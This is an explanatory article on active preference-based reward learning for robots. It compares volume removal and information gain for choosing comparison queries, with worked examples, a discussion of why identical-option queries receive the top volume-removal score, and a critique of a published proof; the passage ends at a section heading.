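# Volume removal and information gain as criteria for choosing which comparisons to ask a person

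## What is a comparison query, and why does it matter which one is asked?

Active preference-based reward learning teaches a robot what a person wants by having the person compare behaviours. The robot shows two or more things it could do and asks which is best, a question called a comparison query. It uses the answer to revise its estimate of the person's priorities before it asks again. The method is "active" because the robot scores candidate queries and asks the one that scores highest, instead of showing behaviours at random. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, scored queries by volume removal. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, argued for information gain instead. The rest of the set-up has changed much less. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot still shows two behaviours and asks which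 the person prefers, choosing the pair by information gain.

### Why comparisons

Bıyık and colleagues open with the example of a household robot that collects plates from a kitchen table. People differ on how far the robot should keep from obstacles, how fast it should move, and whether it should take precautions in case it drops a plate. The robot needs a reward function, a formula that gives every behaviour a number (higher is better), and the formula has to fit its particular user.

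One way to learn a person's reward function is to have the person show the robot what to do. In inverse reinforcement learning, the person steers the robot through the task, and an algorithm looks for a reward function under which those demonstrations are close to the best available behaviour. This works badly when the person can't steer well. Sadigh and colleagues gave the motion of a many-jointed arm and an aggressive driving manoeuvre as examples. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) asked 15 people to guide the seven-jointed arm of a Fetch robot by keyboard towards a goal, keeping the arm low and clear of a block. Many of the participants struggled ("I had a hard time controlling the robot", one wrote). The robots that learned from five such demonstrations often did not reach for the goal, partly because the algorithm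 had put too much weight on avoiding the block.

Skilled demonstrators can mislead a robot too. The same paper cites research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

Numerical ratings have problems too. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) contrasts asking a person to rate the safety of a manoeuvre from 1 to 10 with asking which of two manoeuvres is safer. To rate consistently, a person has to apply the same scale across dozens of clips, whereas a comparison only requires considering two. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a paper on a software library for these methods, also lists a higher mental load among the drawbacks of ratings.

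Comparisons still take time and effort. The 15 people in the Fetch study also trained the arm with a second system, which used one demonstration and then 15 comparison queries. They preferred it by a significant margin, but they did not rate it as significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Several complained that the system took roughly 45 seconds to generate each query, and one found it tricky to work out what the queries were meant to find out.

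### Trajectories, features and reward weights

A trajectory, written $\xi$, is the full record of one behaviour: the states the robot passes through and the actions it takes. A designer boils each trajectory down to a few features, numbers that summarise what a person might care about. In a simulated driving task that recurs in these experiments, the features are the car's distance from the centre of the lane, its speed, its heading and its smallest distance to another vehicle. Writing $\Phi(\xi)$ for the list of feature values, the reward is a weighted sum:

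$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

The robot can compute the features but does not know the reward weights $w$, which represent how much this person cares about each feature and whether they want more or less of it.

The difference in reward between two trajectories is $w \cdot \psi$, where $\psi = \Phi(\xi_1) - \Phi(\xi_2)$ is the difference in their features, so the robot needs only $\psi$ to compare them. A perfectly consistent person picks the first trajectory when $w \cdot \psi$ is positive and the second when it is negative. Bıyık and Sadigh write this preference as the sign of $w \cdot \psi$ in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018).

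The weighted sum is a strong assumption and is sometimes wrong. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes a mini-golf task with eight targets in which the best shots under any linear reward lie near the corners of the area the robot can hit. A linear reward therefore can't represent the preferences of a person whose favourite target is in the middle. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a flexible model that can put a peak anywhere. In the mini-golf study, this model predicted people's choices significantly better after 15 queries. Most work on volume removal and information gain still uses the linear form because it has only a few unknowns and keeps the calculations tractable.

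### From one answer to a belief

Real people are not perfectly consistent, least of all when two options are close. The answer model therefore gives each possible answer a probability. The usual choice is the softmax:

$$P(\text{person picks } \xi_k \mid w) = \frac{\exp(R(\xi_k))}{\sum_{\xi \in Q} \exp(R(\xi))}$$

Here $Q$ is the set of trajectories in the query. With two options, the probability of choosing the first reduces to $1/(1+\exp(-w \cdot \psi))$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. A reward gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%, so the model predicts fewer mistakes as the gap grows.

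The robot then works backwards from answers to weights with Bayes' rule. It starts from a belief, a probability distribution over the possible reward weights, and multiplies the probability of each candidate $w$ by the probability that a person with those weights would have given the answer it just heard. Rescaling so that everything sums to 1 gives the new belief. (This assumes that each answer depends only on the current query and on $w$, and not on what the person said earlier.)

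Suppose a robot is learning how a person weighs two features, speed and clearance from other cars. The person is either hurried, with weights $w = (0.8, 0.6)$, or cautious, with $w = (0, 1)$, and the robot starts at 50% for each. It shows the person a fast trajectory with little clearance and a slow one with more clearance, with feature difference $\psi = (3, -2)$.

| | Hurried | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
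| Belief before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reward gap $w \cdot \psi$ | 1.2 | −2.0 |
| Probability of picking the fast trajectory | 0.769 | 0.119 |
| Belief × probability | 0.384 | 0.060 |
| Belief after the person picks "fast" | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The two products in the fourth row sum to 0.444, and dividing each by that sum gives the last row. The sum is also the probability of the answer "fast" that the robot would have predicted before asking, averaged over its belief. This probability and the 0.556 for "slow" form the predicted answer distribution, which both scores use. If the person had picked the slow trajectory, the probability of the hurried candidate would have dropped to 0.21.

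Now consider a different query, with $\psi = (1, 2)$. The first trajectory is faster and roomier than the second, and the reward gap is 2.0 for both the hurried person and the cautious one. Each would pick the first trajectory 88% of the time, so either answer leaves the belief at 50/50. The robot learns nothing from this query, even though the two clips look plainly different and the person can answer without much trouble.

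With two candidates, a robot can keep its whole belief in a table. But real weights vary continuously, and even a grid with 100 values for each of the four driving weights would have 100 million cells. Each answer also multiplies the belief by another softmax factor, and the product soon has no convenient formula for its averages. So the robot keeps a set of samples, which are weight vectors drawn in proportion to their probability, and uses plain averages over them in place of averages over the belief. Bıyık and colleagues drew their samples with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk through weight space that always accepts a step to a more probable point and sometimes accepts a step to a less probable one. The algorithm uses only ratios of probabilities, so the robot never has to compute the rescaling constant. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*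 (2024) speeds up the sampling by replacing the answer model with a log-concave approximation, which has no separate peaks where the walk could get stuck.

Researchers usually care only about the direction of $w$, which describes what the person wants, because doubling every weight doubles every reward without changing the ranking of trajectories. The length of $w$ describes how decisive the person is, and it does affect the answer model. For example, doubling the hurried person's weights raises the probability of "fast" in the table from 0.77 to 0.92. The papers limit the length of $w$ to at most 1, and a designer who wants to model more or less decisive people can multiply the rewards in the softmax by a separate temperature parameter.

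### How much one answer can tell

The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, because an observer can nearly always guess the result. The same formula applies to the belief over weights. In the worked case, the belief's entropy starts at 1 bit and falls to 0.57 bits after the answer "fast".

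An answer can't carry more information than its entropy, so a choice between two options yields at most 1 bit (and a choice among $K$ options at most $\log_2 K$ bits). That is very little compared with a demonstration, where the robot sees what the person does at every time step. Even if every answer is correct and splits the remaining possibilities exactly in half, 15 answers can distinguish at most 32,768 possibilities, enough for only 13 values of each of four weights.

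Random queries fall far short of the ideal because many pairs contain one trajectory that nearly every plausible person would prefer, as in the faster-and-roomier example. This tends to get worse as the robot learns, because a narrower belief lets it predict more of the answers. An answer it predicts with 95% confidence provides at most 0.29 bits but takes the same amount of the person's time.

The query whose answer the robot can predict least may still teach it very little, because 1 bit is only the most an answer can provide. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a car learning how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph, that asks whether the person would prefer 24.9 or 25.1. The question splits the range in half, but the person can't tell the two speeds apart and more or less guesses. The answer is therefore as unpredictable as a coin toss, and it gives the car almost no information about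 the person's preferred merging speed.

### One question at a time

Once a score has been chosen, the robot computes it for each candidate query under its current belief, asks the best one, updates the belief with the answer, and repeats. To obtain candidates, Sadigh and colleagues synthesised new pairs of trajectories by continuous optimisation, while Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 random pairs in advance, stored their features, and scored every pair for each question.

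This method is greedy because it picks the query that looks best for the next update and ignores what might follow. In principle, the robot could do better by planning a whole sequence, with a different follow-up for every possible answer. But with 500,000 candidate queries and two answers to each, every step multiplies the number of possible histories by a million, so planning three questions ahead means considering $10^{18}$ histories. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm's running time stays manageable as the problem grows. Nearly everyone therefore uses a greedy method, and the quality of the questions depends on the score.

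To find out which score works better, researchers need a measure of how much the robot has learned. The usual one is alignment, which Sadigh and colleagues introduced. It takes the cosine of the angle between the true weights $w^*$ and each of the $M$ samples in the belief, and averages:

$$m = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{w} \frac{w^* \cdot w}{\|w^*\| \, \|w\|}$$

An alignment of 1 means that every sample points in the true direction, while samples at right angles to it would give 0. In the worked case, the cosine between the two candidates is 0.6. If the person is hurried, alignment starts at 0.80 and rises to 0.95 after the answer "fast". If the person is cautious and picked "fast" by mistake, it drops to 0.65, so a single wrong answer can leave the robot with a worse estimate than it had before asking.

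The formula needs the true weights, which are known only in a simulation, where an invented person answers according to the softmax. With real participants, researchers ask how well they like the result instead. In simulations, experimenters plot alignment against the number of questions and look for the curve that climbs fastest. In the simulated Fetch task, for instance, Bıyık and colleagues found that a robot that started from one demonstration needed 10 queries to reach an alignment that took 20 queries without it. Alignment treats all errors of the same angle alike, though some of them may hardly change what the robot does. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) states the goal more loosely, as agreement with the true reward under a metric that it leaves open.

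## What does volume removal measure?

Volume removal scores a query by how much of the space of possible reward weights the answer is expected to eliminate. The geometry of this space is simplest when the person never makes a mistake.

### Cutting up the space of weights

Suppose there are only two features, so that every candidate $w$ is a point in a disc of radius 1, and the robot has no reason yet to favour any part of the disc. A query with feature difference $\psi$ corresponds to a straight line through the centre, at right angles to $\psi$. The sign of $w \cdot \psi$, and with it the person's choice, flips from one side of the line to the other. The answer therefore tells the robot which half of the disc contains the true weights, and the robot discards the other half. (With three features the disc becomes a ball and the line becomes a plane. The algebra is the same for any number.)

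Every later line also passes through the centre, so the remaining region is a wedge. A question that bisects the wedge removes half of it whichever way the person answers, and ten such questions in a row narrow the direction of $w$ to 0.35 degrees. An uneven cut removes less on average. If a question splits a 90-degree wedge into 80 and 10 degrees, there is an 8/9 chance that the answer removes only the 10 degrees and a 1/9 chance that it removes the 80. The average is about 20% of the wedge, against 50% for a bisection. If the line misses the wedge, all the remaining candidates imply the same answer and the robot removes nothing.

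Machine-learning researchers call the set of candidates that fit every answer so far the version space. The idea of shrinking it quickly predates its use in robotics. *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces* (2012) applies the same geometry to classifiers that sort examples by which side of a plane they fall on. It measures progress as $1 - P(V_t)$, where $P(V_t)$ is the share of the starting belief that remains after $t$ queries.

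### Why a greedy robot does reasonably well

Golovin and Krause's *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) gives a condition under which a robot loses little by picking one question at a time instead of planning a whole sequence. Submodularity is a formal version of diminishing returns. For example, a new sensor adds less coverage to a building with many sensors than to one with few. Adaptive submodularity extends this to decisions that depend on what happened earlier. It requires that the expected benefit of a given step never goes up as other observations come in. If the objective also never falls, a greedy method achieves on average at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best possible plan would achieve in the same number of steps. Under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no efficient algorithm can do better in general.

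Golovin and Krause showed that the amount of version space removed meets the condition. For a two-way question there is a short argument. Let $a$ be the amount of belief on one side of the cut and $b$ the amount on the other. The person's answer falls on the $a$ side with probability $a/(a+b)$ and removes $b$, or on the $b$ side with probability $b/(a+b)$ and removes $a$. The expected removal is

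$$\frac{a}{a+b}\,b + \frac{b}{a+b}\,a = \frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

which is the harmonic mean of $a$ and $b$. Answers to other questions can only shrink $a$ and $b$, and a harmonic mean can't rise when either of its parts shrinks. So no question becomes more valuable, by this measure, because the robot asked something else first.

### When people make mistakes

If each answer eliminated every candidate that disagreed with it, one mistake by the person would permanently discard the true weights. Sadigh and colleagues therefore have each answer lower the probability of the candidates that fit it badly. The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, but it measures the total probability before rescaling. That total starts at 1 and shrinks with each answer, and the amount it loses is the "volume removed".

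If the hurried and cautious candidates from the earlier example each start at 50% and the query is $\psi = (3, -2)$, the answer "fast" would remove exactly 0.5 if people never made mistakes, because it would eliminate the cautious candidate. Under the softmax, the two products sum to 0.444, so the answer removes 0.556. Most of this loss (0.440) comes from the cautious candidate. The other 0.116 comes from the hurried one, even though a hurried person would usually answer "fast", because the softmax gives a 23% chance that such a person would answer "slow".

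Some versions of the likelihood lack this property. To speed up the sampling of weights, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* replaces the softmax with $\min(1, \exp(I\, w \cdot \psi))$, where $I$ is $+1$ if the person picked the first trajectory and $-1$ if they picked the second. Candidates that agree with the answer keep all the belief assigned to them, and those that disagree lose more of it the larger the reward gap. In the example, after the answer "fast", the hurried candidate would keep all its belief and the cautious one would keep 13.5%. This is closer to the original picture of a cut, but the values for the two answers no longer add up to 1, so they aren't really probabilities. The derivations below use the softmax.

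### The worst case and the average

Before asking, the robot doesn't know which answer it will get, so it has to combine the possible removals into one score. Write $p_q$ for the predicted probability of answer $q$:

$$p_q = \mathbb{E}_w[P(q \mid w)]$$

The probability $p_q$ that the robot gives to answer $q$ is also the volume that remains after that answer, because both are calculated by multiplying the belief by $P(q \mid w)$ and adding up the result over $w$. Answer $q$ therefore removes a volume of $1 - p_q$, so the less likely the robot thinks an answer is, the more volume that answer removes.

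One way to get a score is to assume the less helpful answer. The robot then maximises

$$\min\{\mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(\xi_1 \mid w)],\; \mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(\xi_2 \mid w)]\} = \min\{1 - p_1,\; 1 - p_2\},$$

where $P(\xi_1 \mid w)$ is the probability that the person picks the first trajectory. Bıyık and Sadigh give this worst-case form when they restate the 2017 method, and they describe the minimum as protection against whichever way the person's preference turns out to go.

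The other way is to average over the answers, weighting each by how likely it is. Bıyık and colleagues define volume removal like this in their APReL library, as the expected difference between the belief before the answer and the unnormalised belief after it. Since answer $q$ arrives with probability $p_q$ and removes $1 - p_q$,

$$\sum_q p_q (1 - p_q) = \sum_q p_q - \sum_q p_q^2 = 1 - \sum_q p_q^2.$$

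The expected form of volume removal is thus one minus the sum of the squared predicted answer probabilities. The reward weights affect the score only through those probabilities, so two queries with the same predicted answer distribution get the same score, however differently they would change the belief.

With two options, $p_2 = 1 - p_1$, so the expected form becomes $2p_1(1 - p_1)$ and the worst-case form is the smaller of $p_1$ and $1 - p_1$. Both have a maximum of 0.5 at $p_1 = 0.5$ and fall steadily as the robot's prediction becomes more lopsided, so they rank all two-option queries in the same order.

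With three or more options, the worst-case and expected forms can rank queries differently. Suppose the predicted answer probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for one query, and 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 for another. The worst-case form favours the first query (0.5 against 0.45), since every answer to it removes at least half the volume. The expected form favours the second (0.596 against 0.5), because it splits the belief among three possible answers rather than two. Bıyık notes that a robot can apply volume removal to several other types of comparative question, so the difference can matter in practice.

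Applied to the two queries from the earlier example, the formulas give:

| | $\psi = (3, -2)$: fast against roomy | $\psi = (1, 2)$: one trajectory faster and roomier |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted answer distribution | 0.444 / 0.556 | 0.881 / 0.119 |
| Worst-case volume removal | 0.444 | 0.119 |
| Expected volume removal | 0.494 | 0.210 |
| Expected removal if people never erred | 0.5 | 0 |
| Belief in "hurried" afterwards | 0.87 or 0.21 | 0.50 either way |

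Both forms rank the queries correctly. But the robot learns nothing about who the person is from the faster-and-roomier query, so that query should score zero. It does when answers are error-free. The softmax raises its expected score to 0.21, entirely because the person might answer by mistake.

### The same formula under another name

The sum-of-squares formula had already appeared in work on labelling data. In *Active Learning for Probabilistic Hypotheses Using the Maximum Gibbs Error Criterion* (2013), Cuong, Lee and colleagues proposed choosing the example with the highest Gibbs error, defined as $1 - \sum_y p[y]^2$, where $p[y]$ is the predicted probability of label $y$. The Gibbs error is the chance that a label drawn at random from the predictions is wrong. In the robot's case, it is the chance that an answer simulated with a $w$ sampled from the belief differs from the real answer.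 *Effective Version Space Reduction for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) explicitly connects this to volume, describing the Gibbs error as the average share of the remaining belief that a label removes.

Cuong and colleagues point out that for two labels their criterion picks the same example as two more familiar rules. One chooses the example whose predicted label has the highest entropy, and the other chooses the example where the learner is least confident in its best guess. Volume removal with two options is therefore a form of uncertainty sampling, in which the robot asks the question whose answer it is least able to predict.

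They also proved that when labels are noisy, greedy selection achieves at least $1 - 1/e$ of the best possible result. Their proof turns each noisy candidate into many error-free ones, which I think is the clearest way to understand what "volume" means when people can make mistakes.

The hurried candidate, for example, splits into a copy that will answer "fast", with 77% of its belief, and a copy that will answer "slow", with 23%. The cautious candidate splits 12% to 88%. Each copy has a fixed answer, so a reply of "fast" eliminates every "slow" copy. Those copies held 0.116 and 0.440 of the belief, the same amounts as before. Soft volume removal is therefore an ordinary cut through a space where each point combines a set of weights with a list of the slips the person will make.

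That space suits the problem Cuong and colleagues were working on. They assume a pool of examples whose labels are fixed in advance but hidden. The learner's job is to get those labels right, so finding out that a document has an unexpected label is progress. On seven tasks of sorting newsgroup posts into two topics, their criterion reached an average area under the curve of 93.0, against 83.4 for passive learning. But a robot learning reward weights doesn't need to know that a person answered question 12 by mistake, and eliminating a possible mistake raises the score as much as eliminating a possible set of weights.

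### What the convergence guarantee covers

Sadigh and colleagues gave a bound on the number of questions their method needs to converge. As Bıyık and Sadigh restate it, a robot that asks the highest-scoring query each time removes at least $1 - \epsilon$ times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if it asks $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ times as many questions. With the same number of questions, the guarantee is 63%, which matches Golovin and Krause's bound. Guaranteeing 95% takes three times as many questions, and guaranteeing 99% takes 4.6 times as many.

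The result assumes that people answer with exactly the probabilities in the softmax model. The proof also ignores the errors from representing the belief by a finite set of samples and from searching for the best query. The search error matters because the search is non-convex, with many local peaks in the score, and an optimiser can stop at a poor one.

The starting belief is another assumption. *Robustness of Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning Against Prior Misspecification* (2016) shows that replacing one starting belief with another changes the volume removed by a given set of answers by at most the distance between the two beliefs, so a slightly wrong starting belief weakens the guarantee only slightly.

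A larger limitation is that the guarantee concerns volume, and a robot can remove a lot of volume while learning little about the person. This can happen for at least three reasons.

Fractions of volume are a coarse measure to begin with. In the disc, the best plan with ten questions removes 99.9% of the volume and leaves a wedge of 0.35 degrees. A robot that asks 30 questions and removes 95% of that amount has met the guarantee, but it may still have a wedge of 18 degrees, which five perfect bisections would have beaten. (A greedy robot that can bisect the disc every time does as well as the best plan, so this shows how loose the bound is and doesn't predict how the method will perform.)

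Volume can also be small while the remaining candidates are far apart. With a third feature, the disc of possible weights becomes a ball. Suppose the robot asks ten questions that all trade off the first two features and hold the third equal. Each question can cut the remaining volume exactly in half and get the top score. After ten error-free answers, 99.9% of the ball is gone, but the remaining sliver runs the full length of the third axis, so the answers don't show whether the person wants more or less of the third feature. Any score that depends only on how evenly the answers divide the belief has this weakness.

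The third reason applies only when people make mistakes. If a robot asks the faster-and-roomier question ten times in a row, each answer leaves an average of 79% of the remaining volume, so the ten answers remove about 91% in total. The robot's belief is still 50% hurried and 50% cautious. A robot that maximises the score would choose the fast-against-roomy query instead, but the example shows that a bound on volume removed can't by itself imply a bound on the error in $w$. Bıyık and colleagues later argued against the score using a more extreme query, one whose options are identical.

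### Building the questions, and testing them on driving

Bıyık and Sadigh averaged the predicted answer probabilities over 1,000 samples of $w$. These averages change smoothly with $\psi$, so the robot can improve a query by small adjustments. In the driving task, it adjusts the starting state, the actions of the other cars and the two sequences of controls that produce the trajectories. It chooses each step with a quasi-Newton method, which uses the slope of the score and an estimate of its curvature. Because the robot adjusts controls and simulates the result, every trajectory it shows is one the car could drive.

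Sadigh and colleagues tested this in simulated driving against methods that did not choose queries actively and methods that did not synthesise them. Their method converged faster to the desired reward than either. The comparison with non-synthesised queries suggests that part of the gain came from constructing good questions instead of choosing from existing ones.

They then ran a study with real people and recovered similar driving preferences across participants. Bıyık and Sadigh found the same pattern in their own study and attributed it to the task, which mostly captures ordinary driving, where most people want to stay in lane and avoid collisions. This agreement suggests that the method learns something sensible, but it is a weak test of whether the method can tell one person's priorities from another's.

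In 2018, Bıyık and Sadigh tested the method in simulation. In one artificial task, the controls were themselves the features, so the optimiser could reach any $\psi$ directly. Averaged over ten runs with noisy simulated answers, one-at-a-time volume removal beat both random questions and every method that chose questions in batches. On a lunar-lander task and a ball-tossing task, with simulated people who never erred, it did worse than the batch methods, which picked from a pool of ready-made trajectories. Bıyık and Sadigh suspected that the optimiser was getting stuck on local peaks, an error that the convergence proof ignores. The method was also slow, taking an average of 79 seconds to produce one query in the driving task and 189 seconds in a swimming task.

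## Why does volume removal give its top score to a question with identical options?

Suppose a robot plays a clip, plays the same clip again and asks which of the two the person prefers. Bıyık and colleagues call this a trivial query, and in 2019 they proved that no question has a higher volume-removal score, even though the answer can't reveal anything about the person's priorities.

Their Theorem 1 has two parts. With $K$ options, the score can't exceed $1 - 1/K$, and a trivial query reaches that limit. Both parts follow from the sum-of-squares form of the score, $1 - \sum_q p_q^2$, where $p_q$ is the predicted probability of answer $q$. Since the $K$ probabilities sum to 1,

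$$\sum_q \left(p_q - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2 = \sum_q p_q^2 - \frac{2}{K} + \frac{1}{K} = \sum_q p_q^2 - \frac{1}{K}.$$

The left side is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. The sum of the $p_q^2$ is therefore at least $1/K$, and the score is at most $1 - 1/K$, with equality only when the robot considers all $K$ answers equally likely. In a trivial query, every option has the same reward whatever the weights are, so the softmax gives each option a probability of exactly $1/K$. Averaging over the belief doesn't change this probability, so the query gets the maximum score of $1 - 1/K$.

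Two options can look different to a person and still count as identical. The robot compares trajectories only through their features, so it can't distinguish overtaking on the left from overtaking on the right if no feature records the side. The person may firmly prefer one, but $\psi$ is zero and the question gets the top score.

The limit also rises with the number of options, $K$. Ten copies of one clip score 0.9, while the most informative question possible with two options scores 0.5. A robot free to set $K$ would therefore choose the ten copies.

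### A slip in the published proof

Bıyık and colleagues' own proof reaches the same limit through a middle line that doesn't match their definition of the score. The line reads

$$1 - \mathbb{E}_w\Big[\sum_q P(q \mid w)^2\Big],$$

which squares each candidate's answer probabilities and then averages. The formula they give for computing the score from samples averages first and then squares. The two differ by a variance, because $\mathbb{E}_w[P(q \mid w)^2] = p_q^2 + \mathrm{Var}_w[P(q \mid w)]$. The published line is thus lower than the real score by the total amount that the candidate weights disagree about the answer.

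The theorem still holds. For any single $w$ the $K$ probabilities sum to 1, so by the algebra above their squares sum to at least $1/K$. The average of that sum over $w$ is therefore also at least $1/K$. A trivial query has no variance, so both expressions equal $1 - 1/K$ for it.

But the slip changes how the trivial query compares with good questions. If every candidate would answer a two-option question with near certainty, half of them one way and half the other, the question's real score is 0.5, the same as the trivial query's. Under the published line, its score would be roughly 0, so the trivial query would win and the most informative question would rank last. Bıyık and colleagues say that the two questions tie, so they evidently meant the sum-of-squares form.

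The conference version has the same line, and so does the 2020 follow-up, in which Bıyık and colleagues repeat the theorem with one correction. The 2020 theorem calls the trivial query "a" global solution instead of "the" global solution, as the 2019 theorem did, because other queries can tie with it.

### Where the volume goes

Before rescaling, answer $q$ multiplies the belief in each candidate $w$ by $P(q \mid w)$. When a question has two identical options, this factor is one half for every candidate, so the total falls from 1 to 0.5, which counts as 0.5 of volume removed. Rescaling then doubles every value and restores the original belief.

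The robot learns about the candidates only when an answer changes its relative belief in them. By Bayes' rule, an answer multiplies the ratio of the robot's belief in $w$ to its belief in $w'$ by $P(q \mid w)/P(q \mid w')$. If every candidate loses the same share of belief, these ratios don't change, however large the share is. In terms of the error-free copies from the previous section, half the copies of each candidate would have answered "first" and half "second". The person's answer eliminates half of each candidate's copies, and the robot learns only which way the person guessed.

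Four questions show how little the score depends on what the robot learns. Suppose there are four candidates, each starting with a 25% probability, and every question has two options.

| Query | Chance that each candidate picks option one | Predicted chance of "one" | Volume removal | Belief after "one" (%) | Belief after "two" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25, 25, 25, 25 |
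| B | 0.55, 0.55, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 27.5, 27.5, 22.5, 22.5 | 22.5, 22.5, 27.5, 27.5 |
| C | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 47.5, 47.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5, 47.5, 47.5 |
| D | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.365 | 32.2, 32.2, 32.2, 3.3 | 2.1, 2.1, 2.1, 93.8 |

Query A has identical options. An answer to query B barely changes the belief, while an answer to query C nearly rules out two of the four candidates. All three queries remove a volume of 0.5, so they get the same score. In C, 95% of that loss falls on the two candidates that disagree with the answer, whereas in A it falls equally on all four, but the score depends only on the total.

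If the only problem were that useless questions tie with good ones, a designer could fix it with a rule for breaking ties. Query D shows that this isn't enough. Three times out of four, the person picks option one and the robot all but rules out the fourth candidate. The rest of the time the person picks option two, and the fourth candidate jumps from 25% to 94%. This is far more useful than A, yet volume removal ranks D below A because the robot can partly predict the answer. (Information gain puts the four in the order C, D, B, A.)

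The convergence guarantee's main weakness is that it provides little information about learning, and trivial queries are the extreme case. Ten trivial queries in a row would remove 99.9% of the volume, as much as any strategy can with ten two-option questions, but would leave the belief unchanged. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in 2020.

### Questions that are hard to answer

Bıyık and colleagues' second complaint is that volume removal can give the maximum score to two questions even when one is more informative and easier to answer. They illustrate this with a pair of questions close to A and C. In the first, $Q_A$, a person with any of the candidate weights is equally likely to pick either option. In the second, $Q_B$, a person with any of half the candidate weights would almost certainly pick one option, and a person with any of the other half would almost certainly pick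 the other. $Q_B$ is the more informative question. It is also easier, because one option stands out whatever the person wants, while $Q_A$ requires a choice between things the person values equally.

Nobody would deliberately show a person the same clip twice, but a question with two nearly identical options is more plausible. The paper gives a kitchen version of the merging-speed question as an example. The robot treats every speed from 0 to 10 m/s as equally likely to be the person's favourite for reaching for a plate, so it asks whether they would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 m/s.

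The paper doesn't give a reward function for this example, so suppose the reward falls by 1 for every m/s away from the person's favourite speed. The rewards for 4.9 and 5.1 m/s then differ by at most 0.2, and under the softmax the person picks the better option at most 55% of the time, which is almost exactly query B. If the robot asks about 2 and 8 m/s instead, the person picks the speed nearer their favourite 93% of the time, averaged over the range. The robot's prediction is 50/50 in both cases, so both questions score 0.5.

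Bıyık and colleagues describe volume removal as selecting the question that compares 4.9 with 5.1. Strictly, the two questions have the same score, so which one the person sees depends on how the robot breaks the tie.

### Ties are common

Before the first answer, every two-option question ties for best. The robot usually starts with a belief that is uniform over all weight vectors of length at most 1. This belief is symmetric about zero, meaning that $w$ and $-w$ are always equally likely. For any $\psi$, the softmax probabilities of picking the first option under $w$ and under $-w$ add up to 1:

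$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot\psi}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{w\cdot\psi}} = 1.$$

Each such pair therefore averages one half, and so does the whole belief. The predicted answer distribution is 50/50 for every question the robot could ask, so the worst-case and expected scores are both 0.5. Because all the questions tie, choosing the first one by score is no better than choosing it at random.

Answers break this symmetry, but questions still tie for the top score. Swapping the two options changes $\psi$ to $-\psi$ and the predicted probability from $p_1$ to $1 - p_1$. So if $\psi$ gradually rotates to the opposite direction at a fixed length, the prediction must pass through 50/50, which gives the top score. If there are at least two features and the robot can produce all the feature differences in between, there is therefore a top-scoring question at every length of $\psi$, from nearly identical clips to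 very different ones.

Sampling error then breaks the ties in favor of the trivial query. For a trivial query, every sample of $w$ contributes exactly 0.5, so the estimate of $p_1$ is exactly 0.5. For a sharp question like C, the samples contribute values near 0 or 1, and the estimate from 1,000 samples is typically off by about 1.4 percentage points. Since the two-option score equals $0.5 - 2(p_1 - 0.5)^2$, an error in either direction lowers it. The average loss is about 0.0004, which is enough to decide between questions whose true scores are equal. The loss is proportional to the variance in the candidates' answers, so it is largest for the questions that would best tell the candidates apart.

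### Did local optima rescue the method?

Volume removal worked in the early experiments, even though a robot that maximised it perfectly could have spent the whole session on trivial queries. Bıyık and colleagues think it works because the optimisation problem is non-convex. An optimiser will often stop at a local peak other than the trivial query, and the question there may be more informative.

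I think this is partly right, but the ties suggest a simpler account. Suppose the optimiser starts from two quite different clips and the robot can predict the answer fairly well. Small adjustments to the clips make the prediction more even until it reaches 50/50. The slope of the score is zero there, so the optimiser stops at a global maximum rather than getting stuck short of one. It could still end up at a useless question, but nothing in the score pulls it further towards identical clips.

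The early experiments also suggest that local optima did more harm than good. Sadigh tried a version of the task in which the algorithms chose feature differences directly instead of producing trajectories. Choosing questions actively still helped, but synthesising them no longer had an advantage over searching a fixed set. Sadigh explains this partly by noting that a discrete search doesn't get stuck in local optima. This fits the two tasks in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* where searching a pool beat continuous optimisation.

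A search that scores every question in a pool can't stop at a local peak, so it would have done badly if those peaks were all that kept the robot away from trivial queries. But a pool contains few trivial queries, because random pairs of trajectories are rarely alike. If the feature differences were spread evenly through a four-dimensional ball, only one pair in 10,000 would have a $\psi$ shorter than a tenth of the maximum, or about 50 pairs in a pool of 500,000.

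Sadigh's simulated person also never made a mistake, which makes hard questions less of a problem. They are still inefficient, because the robot allows for mistakes when it updates its belief. In the four-candidate example, about 15 error-free answers to question B would shift the belief as far as one answer to C.

### A likelihood that gives identical options zero

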